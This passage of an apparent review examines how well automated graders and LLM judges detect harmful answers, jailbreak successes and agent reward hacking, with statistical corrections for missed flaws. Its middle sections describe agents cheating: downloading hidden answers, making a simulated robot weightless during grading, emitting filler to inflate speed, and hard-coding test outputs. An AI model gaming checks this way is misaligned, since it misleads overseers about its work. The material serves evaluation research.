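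The three graders that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style may have made them less likely to flag any answer, harmful or not. This explains nearly all of the change for ShieldGemma, whose sensitivity (d′) falls only from 1.28 to 1.23. The HarmBench classifier's d′ falls from 1.95 to 1.44, which suggests it also got worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 answers of each kind.

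Text written to mislead a grader can cause far more grading errors. Eiras and colleagues and Gao each found graders that such text fooled every time.

### New attacks, models and topics

Developers usually validate a grader on a fixed set of answers, but evaluators use it on new attacks and new models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate graders are under these conditions. They ran five kinds of attack on four models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and two other graders on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

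On average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on the topic and on the combination of attack and model. On requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the decision threshold didn't fix the problem. JailJudge, another grader, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack, so it could barely rank harmful answers above harmless ones.

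The comparison with a coin flip applies only to a difficult subset of answers. To save labour, people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. That left out the plain refusals, on which most graders probably do well. They judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. (In the paper, the percentages for harmful and harmless answers are accidentally swapped.)

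The study shows very little about what StrongREJECT misses, because nobody labelled the answers it scored low. Harmful answers with no obvious signs of harm are probably more likely to get low scores, so the sample may well leave out the subtlest cases.

False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, and evaluators normally count the attack as successful if the grader flags even one answer as harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping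 at the first.

The paper also offers a reduced benchmark of the 41 requests whose answers the graders labelled most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks more reliable by removing the requests that the graders handle badly, so a model could do well on the reduced set and still give harmful answers of the kinds that graders can't recognise.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

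Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to all 400 HarmBench requests with 12 different prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but some told the judge to examine each claim separately and others asked for one overall verdict. Some also described the judge as a safety expert.

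The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across prompts, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Small changes in wording accounted for most of this difference, as the share still varied by up to 20.1 points among prompts with the same structure and kind of role description. GPT-4.1's share stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 nearly always ranked as the least safe model, but the order of models with similar scores often changed.

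Averaged over the six models, the harmful share ranged from about 6% to 18%. Copyright requests probably account for most of that range, because they make up a quarter of the benchmark and their harmful share varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The judge's verdicts on copyright may have depended on whether it counted a close paraphrase of a protected text as harmful, which is a different problem from missing dangerous instructions. Small changes can still matter when harm is rare, as with chemical and biological requests, where the harmful share averaged 5.5% and varied by 4.3 points.

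Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter prompts catch more harm or only raise more false alarms.

### Advice in regulated fields

Violence and crime are fairly easy to recognise, but poor financial advice can look ordinary, and whether it is unsafe may depend on a regulation or a missing warning. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on answers to 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar topics.

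Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha for judgments of whether an English answer was safe was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice and decisions, even though raw agreement on advice and decisions was 74%.

This test had no human labels either, so it measured how often the judges agreed, not how well they detected harmful content. Much of the disagreement may come from a single judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice and decisions unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges called most of them safe. If five of six judges always agree and the sixth always disagrees with them, two-thirds of the pairs of verdicts still match. Some of the verdicts must be wrong, because Haiku was too strict or the others were too lenient.

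The researchers also read some of the English and Hindi answers and found that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to flag missing warnings. The model that wrote the answers often predicted a credit score or made a hiring decision in one confident sentence with no disclaimer. In one case, Gemini rated the English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning. In other cases, its evaluation included a safety problem under another heading but still rated the answer safe.

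For *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three financial experts labelled 1,020 exchanges according to Chinese financial regulations and found 744 of the requests and 315 of the answers unsafe. The best general model, Qwen3.5-397B, had an F1 score of 78.7 for requests and 64.1 for answers. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, multiplied here by 100.

F1 depends partly on how common unsafe items are, so these scores may not mean that unsafe answers are harder to detect than unsafe requests. If F1 measures the unsafe class here, a grader that flagged everything would score 84 on requests and 47 on answers, so the general model did worse than that grader on requests and better on answers. Dou and colleagues' own model, trained on regulation-based examples, scored 90.2 on requests and 85.4 on answers. Its training examples came from the same process as the test exchanges,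 so it may do less well on real customers' questions.

### Harm that lies in one wrong detail

The tests of the HarmBench classifier, StrongREJECT and Llama Guard described above start from requests for something harmful, so they don't cover harmful answers to innocent requests. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler and be told ten times the correct dose, in an answer that doesn't mention violence or crime.

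The people who labelled those answers often deliberately ignored accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because they wanted to measure whether the model complied. Wan and colleagues did the same for requests about weapons and hacking. Such labels are a sensible measure of a model's willingness to help, but a grader can match them perfectly without checking a dose or a number.

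Tests on financial topics mostly use a similar definition of harm. In *ExpGuard* (2026), three bank employees labelled a request unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or advice on getting around the law. In *FinSafetyBench* (2026), annotators with graduate training in finance counted an attack as successful only if the request sought wrongdoing and the reply gave harmful help. An answer that told an honest saver the wrong tax rate wouldn't count as harmful in either test.

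*FinSafetyBench* reports that its judge, Qwen3-32B, detected 91.5% of the successful attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. But the judge had flagged about half of the answers in that check, which makes its detection rate look better than it would be in ordinary use. The reported figures imply that around 96% of the flagged answers and 8 or 9% of the unflagged ones were harmful. If the judge flagged only 100 of 1,000 answers in a full run and those proportions held, it would catch about 96 harmful answers and miss between 70 and 80, for a detection rate of about 55%.

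Ghafouri's test comes closest to measuring whether graders catch a single dangerous detail, though it planted errors in medical agents' records rather than in advice to patients. Misreported lab values were the hardest errors to detect, and showing the judges the agent's reasoning reduced their detection of these errors by 0.18. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

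Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were close to chance on omissions. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing medical judges on plausible subtle errors, such as a nearly correct dose or a borderline lab value. To test judges directly on patient advice, researchers could take a set of sound answers to ordinary health questions and, in each one, make one dose wrong or remove one warning.

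### Panels of judges

Evaluators sometimes combine several judges in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors coincide. If k judges give scores whose errors each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/k + r × (k − 1)/k)

Averaging three independent judges cuts the variance by two-thirds. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, averaging three cuts it by only one-third, and adding more judges can never cut it by more than half. The MedJUDGE review puts the correlation between judges from the same model family at 0.5 or higher and recommends mixing families. That may not be enough, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found about the same correlation between judges from different providers.

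Safety graders seem to share errors. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. One grader was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. Some of these answers may have wrong human labels, which would make all four graders seem to fail together. However, averaging the graders' scores also didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings.

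Majority voting can also make a panel less sensitive than a single judge when flaws are subtle. If three independent judges each catch 80% of harmful answers, a majority catches about 90%, but if each catches only 30%, a majority catches about 22%. Flagging an answer whenever any judge objects would raise the 22% to 66%, but if each judge has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the panel's rate would be about 14%. Neither rule helps when the judges all miss the same answers.

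Adding a different kind of checker may help more than adding another language model. Ghafouri combined the judges with a program that applied fixed rules to the full medical record, and together they detected 97% of the planted errors. But the program, like the gates for medical manuscripts, already had rules for many of the errors it was tested on.

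## Graders of agent behaviour

A chatbot's answer usually fits on a page, but an AI agent can run hundreds of commands before it finishes a task, and its grader reads the transcript of all of them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a collection of transcripts in which agents doing machine-learning research cheated to raise their scores. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands involved in the cheat is one.

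Long transcripts also make false alarms harder to avoid, just as repeated attempts do in jailbreak tests. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent commands and its errors are independent, it will flag 93% of honest transcripts with 264 commands. To keep that figure to 5%, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent command in 5,000.

Checking commands one by one also misses cheats built from steps that are harmless on their own. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Honest agents routinely search the web, download files and reformat data. The submitted answer was correct, so the agent got full marks. The same difficulty arose in the food-ordering study, where the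 conversations were much shorter.

Some effects of an agent's code never appear in the transcript. In another case from *BenchShield*, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. When the grading software ran the program, the program edited the robot's model so that the parts weighed almost nothing, which makes nearly any movement physically possible. The agent never changed the model file directly, so a judge would have to work out from the code in the transcript what the program would do during grading.

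### Planting violations in transcripts

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, extend the planted-flaw test to transcripts. Their software, published by the research organisation RAND, takes a real transcript and the judge's rubric and creates a violation in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the transcript and lists edits to particular messages that would break the rubric.
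2. An editing model makes the edits one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account.
3. A third model keeps a summary of the changed conversation, so that later edits fit it.
4. An optional fourth model checks that the finished transcript really violates the rubric.

The same process can also turn a transcript into one that satisfies the rubric. A person then accepts, changes or rejects the result.

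Dev and colleagues relied heavily on that review when they tried the method on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests. They made 16 violating and 16 compliant transcripts, two of each for each of eight categories such as fraud and cybercrime. Human reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the violating transcripts but in only 2 of the compliant ones. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that wrote the automated edits. Planting violations automatically is therefore hardest for the behaviour that safety evaluators most want to test.

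| | Violations caught (of 16) | False alarms (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 |

Sixteen cases are too few to rank these judges, so they don't support Dev and colleagues' inference that Opus misses more of the subtle violations. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 64% to 97% for a judge that catches 14 of 16, and 44% to 86% for one that catches 11. All the judges saw the same transcripts, which allows a sharper comparison, but it still can't establish a ranking. Even if Opus missed the same two transcripts as another judge plus three more, two equally good judges that disagreed on three transcripts would have all three disagreements go the same way a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 88% and 69% would require roughly 75 violating transcripts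 per judge.

The harness also tests judges of single answers. The results don't support Dev and colleagues' claim that these judges are robust on HarmBench, whose own classifier was discussed earlier with the graders of harmful content, and on FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security risks. In one test, a model rewrote answers so that the correct verdict reversed. The four judges gave the new correct verdict 63% of the time on average for HarmBench and 50% for FORTRESS, where guessing would also get 50%. The rewrites were supposed to be clear reversals, so subtle changes don't explain the judges' errors.

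The rewrites may be part of the cause. GPT-4o mini wrote them and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own rewrites. The human reviewers changed none of the rewrites, which is surprising given how many of the violating transcripts needed repair. The samples were also small, at around ten answers per benchmark.

Dev and colleagues also conclude that formatting changes lower judges' accuracy more than changes in wording do. On HarmBench, judges averaged between 50% and 62% accuracy when answers had extra blank lines, spaces and indentation. But they averaged only 68% on repeated copies of unaltered answers, so much of the error occurred even without formatting changes. On FORTRESS, formatting made little difference.

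### Measuring the detection of reward hacking

Researchers have used automated judges to study reward hacking more than any other kind of agent misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent might copy the expected outputs into its program instead of solving the problem. Three benchmarks measure how well judges detect reward hacking, and they differ greatly in how much they give the judge to read.

Of the studies in this section, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave its judge the least to read. Coding agents received 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained most of the test cases. The judge read the problem and the final program but no transcript. Among 308 programs by two of the agents, GPT-5, as the judge, caught 10 of 12 hacks and raised 3 false alarms.

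This result is good, but little evidence supports it. Both misses came from problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where people could disagree about the right label. GPT-5 missed no hacks on the clearly specified problems, but the two agents hard-coded answers to only about four of them. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. People also reviewed only the programs that at least one detection method had flagged and a sample of the rest, so a hack that every method missed would usually count as sound work.

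Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on longer and more complex tasks. METR's judge missed the same share of hacks, 16.7%, but had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% in Gabor and colleagues' results. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs, so its judge's rates imply about 15 correct flags and 35 false ones.

*EvilGenie* also tried a cheaper detector. The researchers held back up to ten test cases per problem, and treated a program as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Fourteen programs by three agents met this condition:

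| What the program did | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hack | 7 |
| Shortcut that works on many inputs but not all | 3 |
| Honest attempt, too slow | 3 |
| Honest attempt, missed an unusual case | 1 |

Hidden tests also miss some bad work. Three of Claude's shortcut solutions passed every test, visible and hidden. Other hacks were so clumsy that the program failed even the visible tests, so the rule did not apply to them. Still, on the clearly specified problems, no program with copied answers passed all the hidden tests, so hidden tests are a useful first filter for a developer who only cares about hacks that succeed.

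Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on whole conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write exchanges between a user and a coding agent, and told it to let each reward hack emerge gradually, as it might in real work. Three software engineers checked the exchanges. The resulting dataset, TRACE, has 268 conversations with a hack and 249 without, averaging 26 messages.

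The paper reports a "detection rate" of 45% for GPT-5.2, the best judge. This figure is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations, not the share of hacks caught. A judge that passed every conversation in the full dataset would score about 33%, so 45% is a weaker result than it sounds.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 37%. According to Deshpande and colleagues, its flags were always correct but it caught very few hacks. If they calculated the score over all 517 conversations, these results mean that Opus caught at most about 4% of the hacks. Opus had written the conversations itself, so it is unlikely to have missed the hacks because it didn't know how they work.

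The judges did much better when they saw several conversations together. With ten at a time, GPT-5.2's score rose from 45% to 63%, and Opus gained 34 points. Deshpande and colleagues think that honest examples help a judge recognise what is odd about a hacked one. This is plausible, since scores also rose with the share of honest conversations in the group. But a judge may also lower its decision threshold when asked to pick out suspicious cases from a group. For a judge that flags hacking as rarely as Opus, that alone could produce a large gain, and macro F1 can't separate this effect from better recognition.

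### Finding the command

In HackBench, the judge must give a verdict and list the numbered commands in the transcript that make up the hack. The 169 transcripts come from 13 research tasks, and 41 of them contain natural hacks while 128 contain planted ones. Li and colleagues planted hacks because agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few methods.

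GLM-5.2 planted each hack by inserting commands into a real transcript and changing only the later outputs that those commands would have affected. For example, if the commands raised a model's test score, later messages that mentioned the score had to change too. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the commands were a hack and whether the transcript was consistent, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

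The next table gives results for five of the eight judges. Li and colleagues calculate each figure separately for every transcript and then average.

| | Hacking commands found | Flagged commands that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had judged most of the planted hacks to be genuine when someone pointed them out, but they found little more than half of the hacking commands when they had to search for them. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in searching a long transcript rather than recognising a hack. GLM-5.2, which had written the planted hacks, was the worst at finding them.

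Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge would flag a transcript without one. The natural hacks may also be easier to detect than average, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates for people to check, and any hack it overlooked is missing from the set. On the other hand, a judge that detects the cheating but identifies the wrong command gets no credit. Some misses may therefore be cases where the judge only got the location wrong, which matters less to a developer who just wants to know which runs to discard.

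### The hacks that judges miss

Judges are better at spotting hacks that leave evidence in the code. In TRACE, they usually named the right category when an agent had changed a test or written code for particular test cases. They did much worse on leaked information, misused tools and code styled to score well with an automatic checker, where the judge has to understand what the agent was supposed to do.

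Deshpande and colleagues read 34 conversations per model to see how the judges went wrong. The judges often relied on the user's approval. In one type of conversation, a user who hasn't noticed the hack accepts the work, and the judge passes it because "the user explicitly accepted this". Judges also tended to excuse agents that admitted what they had done, for instance that their code was inefficient.

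The judges also mistook some hacks for poor engineering. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow program might raise the time limit instead, which can look like a lazy fix. The researchers tried a more explicit prompt in case their definition of reward hacking was at fault, but the judges still made the mistake. The error occurs when the judge categorizes the problem, after it has already noticed it.

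It isn't always clear that the judge is wrong, though. TRACE counts tangled code and excessive comments as hacks when they serve to raise a score, but plenty of programmers write tangled code without trying to raise a score. The engineers who checked the dataset rejected more of the examples in subjective categories like these than in others.

Some hacks in HackBench require knowledge of the field to recognise. One agent knew the balance of classes in the test set and forced its predictions to match. This exploited a fact about the test, although adjusting predictions to a known class balance can be legitimate statistics in other settings. Another agent, asked to make a language model generate text faster, returned meaningless filler words during the speed measurement. This raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second without making the model any faster.

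### What the transcript leaves out

Zheng and colleagues tested a judge that had the task description, the transcript and the final score, but no records from the computer system the agent ran on. They took human-labelled runs from three public benchmarks and asked the judge three times per run whether the agent had hacked. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. The paper describes the sample as 40 transcripts, but no split of 40 into hacked and honest runs gives both percentages. A sample of 40 runs of each kind would fit, with 26 misses and 25 false alarms.

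Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection. But the judge was right in only 36% of cases, and a judge with no information would be right about half the time, so something must have misled it. Part of the problem may be that benchmarks differ on whether a run counts as a hack when the agent tries to cheat and fails, or gives up cheating and solves the task honestly. Such attempts look bad in a transcript however the run is labelled.

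*BenchShield* names Claude Opus 5 as its evaluation model, the same one that found 73% of the hacking commands in HackBench. The source of the labels helps reconcile the two results. HackBench contains only hacks that someone planted in a transcript or found by reading one, so the evidence is always in the text. The people who labelled the *BenchShield* runs could also consult the grader's code, the scoring records and the system's set-up.

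These records show what a transcript often can't, namely which files the agent could read or change, which of its actions took effect, what went into the grading program and where the final score came from. For example, if a transcript shows an agent overwriting a results file, the agent has faked its score if the grader later read that file, but the attempt achieved nothing if the grader recalculated the results from scratch. Many of the attempts in the *BenchShield* collection relied on a weakness that the grader didn't have, and the labellers could tell only because the scoring records had survived.

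Zheng and colleagues built a system that collects such records during a run. It combines fixed rules with several language-model judges, each of which is given only the evidence for its own question. The system can also withhold a verdict.

| | Called a hack | Not called a hack | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs (60) | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Honest runs (84) | 3 | 71 | 10 |

The paper reports 96% accuracy, excluding the 18 runs without a verdict. If those count as errors, accuracy is 84%. This is still far better than 36%, but the two tests used different runs, and the ones in this paper were probably easier. The hacked runs were replays of known exploits, and 34 of the honest runs executed the task's own reference solution.

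Records alone wouldn't have caught the robot program, because they would correctly show the grading software changing the robot's model. *BenchShield* attributes the tampering to the agent only because one of the judges reads the submitted program and its edit history, which includes a fix for a bug that had stopped the tampering from working. A full check of this kind costs $5 to $10 per run. The fixed rules need no language model and take under two minutes.

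A score on fresh data is another useful record. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raises the public test score but doesn't work on a hidden test set. In one task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can score above 50% except by luck. An agent that reports 75% has fitted its answers to the public test labels, and its score on new labels will fall to about 50%.

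Two judges received the agent's file activity, its final program and its scores on both sets, and agreed on 93.6% of all runs. They agreed least on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. On that task, agents often looked at the test labels without using them in the final program, and the judges had instructions not to flag looking alone. The 93.6% measures how often the judges agreed, not how often they detected a flaw. Both could see the gap between the two scores and may have agreed mainly because they relied on it.

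### Tests that reject sound work

Besides missing bugs, test suites can reject correct programs. Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* had this defect. Some allowed several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one, and others had test cases that contradicted the instructions.

Such tests also seem to encourage cheating. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on the nine defective problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the rest. An agent that has solved a problem correctly but keeps failing the tests has few other ways to pass. Gabor and colleagues treat some of these cases as debatable, since an agent that repairs a wrong test may be helping its user.

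The same defect affects SWE-bench Verified, a much better-known benchmark in which models try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software and tests grade each fix. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of these problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, not counting any with faulty tests among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. OpenAI raised the same concern about SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, in a separate 2026 audit.

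OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. The faulty tests therefore lower some models' scores more than others. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the details that a narrow test requires, while a model that finds its own correct solution fails.

Even when a grader notices every hack, someone has to decide how to score the hacked runs. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers estimates above 16 hours, including the higher figure here, unreliable with its current tasks. The lower figure depends on how well METR's graders detect cheating, because any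 cheat they miss counts as a success and raises the estimate.

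## How missed flaws distort reported results, and when they can be corrected

Evaluations usually report a rate, such as the share of answers that are harmful or of runs in which an agent cheated. In most cases this rate is the share of outputs that the grader flagged, which can be far too low. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, studied language models that recommend products and sometimes name ones that aren't in the shop's catalogue. Researchers usually find these by matching each title against the catalogue with a program that tolerates small differences in wording. On a sample of Amazon toys, the most common matching rule classified 6% of the recommendations as outside the catalogue, while a person who checked the same titles classified 51% that way. The rule accepts a long title that contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry.

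If evaluators know how often a grader misses flaws and how often it raises false alarms, they can sometimes estimate the true rate of flawed outputs from the reported rate.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let t be the true share of flawed outputs, s the grader's detection rate and k its specificity. The grader flags a share s of the flawed outputs and a share 1 − k of the sound ones, so the flagged rate p is

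p = s·t + (1 − k)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (s + k − 1)·t + (1 − k), and solving for t gives

t = (p + k − 1) / (s + k − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and the bottom scales up what is left to make up for the misses. If a grader flags 5% of outputs, the true rate could be any of these:

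| | k = 1 | k = 0.98 | k = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | 5.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| s = 0.5 | 10% | 6.25% | 0% |
| s = 0.2 | 25% | 16.7% | 0% |

In the last column, false alarms alone account for all the flags, so the estimate is zero whatever the detection rate.

The middle column shows the result when testers measure the detection rate on the wrong flaws. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious planted errors but only 20% of the subtle ones that a model really makes. Correcting with s = 0.9 gives 3.4%, which is about a fifth of the true 16.7% and further from it than the uncorrected 5%.

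Missed flaws lower the share of outputs a grader flags, and false alarms raise it. According to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the two errors cancel exactly when the true flaw rate is t = (1 − k)/(2 − s − k), where s is the share of flawed outputs the grader flags and k is the share of unflawed outputs it passes. For s = 0.5 and k = 0.98, that rate is 3.8%. If flaws are rarer than that, the flagged rate is too high.

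When flaws are rare, nearly all outputs are sound, so a small error in the false-alarm rate k shifts the estimate much more than an equal error in the detection rate s. At a true flaw rate of 5%, a one-point error in k shifts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error in s. But testers are likely to make much larger errors in s. A detection rate measured on obvious flaws can be wrong by 70 percentage points, while a false-alarm rate is rarely that far off.

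The same equation applies when a developer sets a limit on the true rate of flawed outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the rate of outputs the judge flags. With s = 0.5 and k = 0.98, a limit of 5% flawed outputs becomes a limit of 4.4% flagged. If the developer believes s is 0.9 when it is actually 0.5, the limit becomes 6.4% flagged, and a model that just meets it has flaws in 9.2% of its outputs.

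### Comparisons that come out backwards

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact flaw rate than about which of two models is safer. Suppose a grader raises no false alarms. Model X has flaws in 10% of its outputs, and the grader catches 80% of them. Model Y has flaws in 20%, but they are subtler and the grader catches only 30%. The measured flaw rates are then 8% for X and 6% for Y, so Y looks safer even though its true rate is twice as high.

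| | True rate | Detection rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Model Y | 20% | 0.3 | 6% |

Model Y looks safer but produces twice as many flawed outputs. Detection rates can differ this much, as they did in ReaLMistake when GPT-4 judged Llama 2's answers and its own.

Correcting both models with the same s and k doesn't help. The two corrected rates then differ by

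(p_X − p_Y) / (s + k − 1)

As long as s + k is more than 1, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference, so applying the same correction to both models cannot reverse a wrong order. The correction makes the error larger, because it divides the raw difference by a number below 1. With s = 0.8 for both models, the corrected rates are 10% for X and 7.5% for Y.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, an alternative explained below.

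| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same s and k for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and k | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

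The shared correction produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is s + k − 1, is 0 for a grader that can't tell flawed answers from sound ones and 1 for a perfect grader. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives roughly the corrected difference of −33.0.

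Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and sharing a correction only if the values are close. This check is sensible but insufficient. On the maths questions, the two models were nearly tied and their values of J weren't measurably different, yet the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen by 6 to 9 points.

A scorer's errors can also distort comparisons between prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that detects whether a model makes false claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score was 0.916 over all prompts, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences.

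In one comparison, Crayton tested a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge against one that neutrally asked it to reconsider. The confident prompt led to 9.3 points more false claims according to the automatic scorer, but only 2.3 points more, with an interval that included zero, according to a separate language model used as a reference. No person labelled the answers, so the study shows that the scorer and the reference gave different estimates of the prompt's effect, but not that the reference was right.

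If s and k are the same for both models or prompts, the flagged rates differ by J times the true difference. The order is correct, but the gap looks too small.

### How uncertain a correction is

To estimate s and k, evaluators have people label some outputs that the grader has also judged. The results are only estimates, so the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. With n graded outputs, a labelled outputs that are flawed and b that are sound, the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* becomes

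variance of t ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + t²·s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)²·k(1 − k)/b] / (s + k − 1)²

The first term of the variance shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, which is cheap, but the other two shrink only when people label more outputs. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate, and the paper adds small adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the earlier grader, with s = 0.5 and k = 0.98, flags 5% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 1,000 outputs chosen at random, of which about 62 are flawed. The corrected estimate is 6.25%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 5%, plus or minus 0.4 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain the true rate.

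The human labels could also be used alone. If 62 or 63 of 1,000 random outputs are flawed, the estimate is again about 6.25%, but plus or minus only 1.5 points, so adding the 10,000 automatic verdicts made the estimate less precise. By a condition in the same paper, a judge with equal s and k can beat human labels alone only if both are above about 0.85, and this threshold rises to about 0.96 when 5% of outputs are flawed. None of the seven judges the paper tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat answers.

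### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't estimate s and k. It starts with the flagged rate in the large set, then adds the misses and subtracts the false alarms found in a random labelled sample:

t = p + (misses − false alarms) / number of labelled outputs

If a grader flags 5% of 10,000 outputs, and human reviewers find that it missed 14 flawed outputs and wrongly flagged 6 good ones in a separate set of 400, the corrected estimate of the flaw rate is 5% + (14 − 6)/400, or 7%.

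PPI++ is a refinement that decides from the data how much weight to give the grader:

t = share of labelled outputs that are flawed + λ × (p − share of labelled outputs that the grader flagged)

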